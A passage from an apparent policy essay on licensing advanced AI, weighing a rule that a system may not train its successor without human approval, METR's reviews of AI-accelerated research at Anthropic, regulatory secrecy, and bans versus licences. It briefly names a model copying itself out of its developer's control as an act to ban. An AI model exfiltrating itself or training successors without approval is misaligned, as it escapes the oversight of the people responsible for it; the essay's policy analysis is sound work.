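**A system that improves its successors.** Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves the training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Under the imagined Act, both would need a licence but neither would be forbidden. The company would commit a crime only if the system started to train its successor without a person's approval. This rule has the advantage of naming a specific act, and an inspector could check the records for the approval.

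The rule would also be easy to satisfy on paper, because an engineer could approve hundreds of runs a day without understanding any of them. The regulator could ask the person responsible to explain a sample of the approvals, and could treat ignorance as a breach. But it would then be judging understanding, and the rule would lose much of the simplicity that makes the 14-day limit easy to enforce.

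Parliament might prefer to act earlier, for example by requiring a special licence once AI had doubled the speed of a company's research. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times was too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

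Secrecy would make such decisions hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An official regulator could read it in confidence, but would have to leave some of the most important evidence out of its published reasons. It often could not publish minutes as full as those in the Crick case.

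### Ban it, or leave it alone

Some people would conclude that governments should ban the most dangerous work instead of licensing it. *Keep the Future Human* argues that a company that has spent heavily on a system will face enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it, so building first and judging safety later is dangerous. A ban also spares the regulator from predicting how a finished system will behave. This is a good argument for banning acts that nobody needs to perform, such as letting a model copy itself out of its developer's control. It is less persuasive for broad bans on ability, which would depend on compute limits that weaken with time and on an agreement between rival powers.

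Others think licensing would do more harm than good. Lorica prefers to apply existing laws to AI products, sector by sector. Carpenter and Ezell note that libertarian critics would rather rely on companies' self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits, but answer that medicine has all of these alongside official approval, so having one is no reason to reject another. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Keep the Future Human still calls for strict liability for the riskiest systems, partly because legislators could enact it sooner than a licensing system.

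A stronger objection is that a licence might reassure people without good reason. Patients reasonably trust a clinic more because the Authority has licensed it. If an AI regulator approved a model on evidence like that in Anthropic's February report, the public might take the approval as proof of safety, and the company could cite it in court after an accident. The regulator could reduce this risk by granting short licences and publishing its doubts along with its decisions. It would also have to be willing to refuse applications. The Authority's applicants have seldom given it cause to do so, so its record offers little guidance on refusal.
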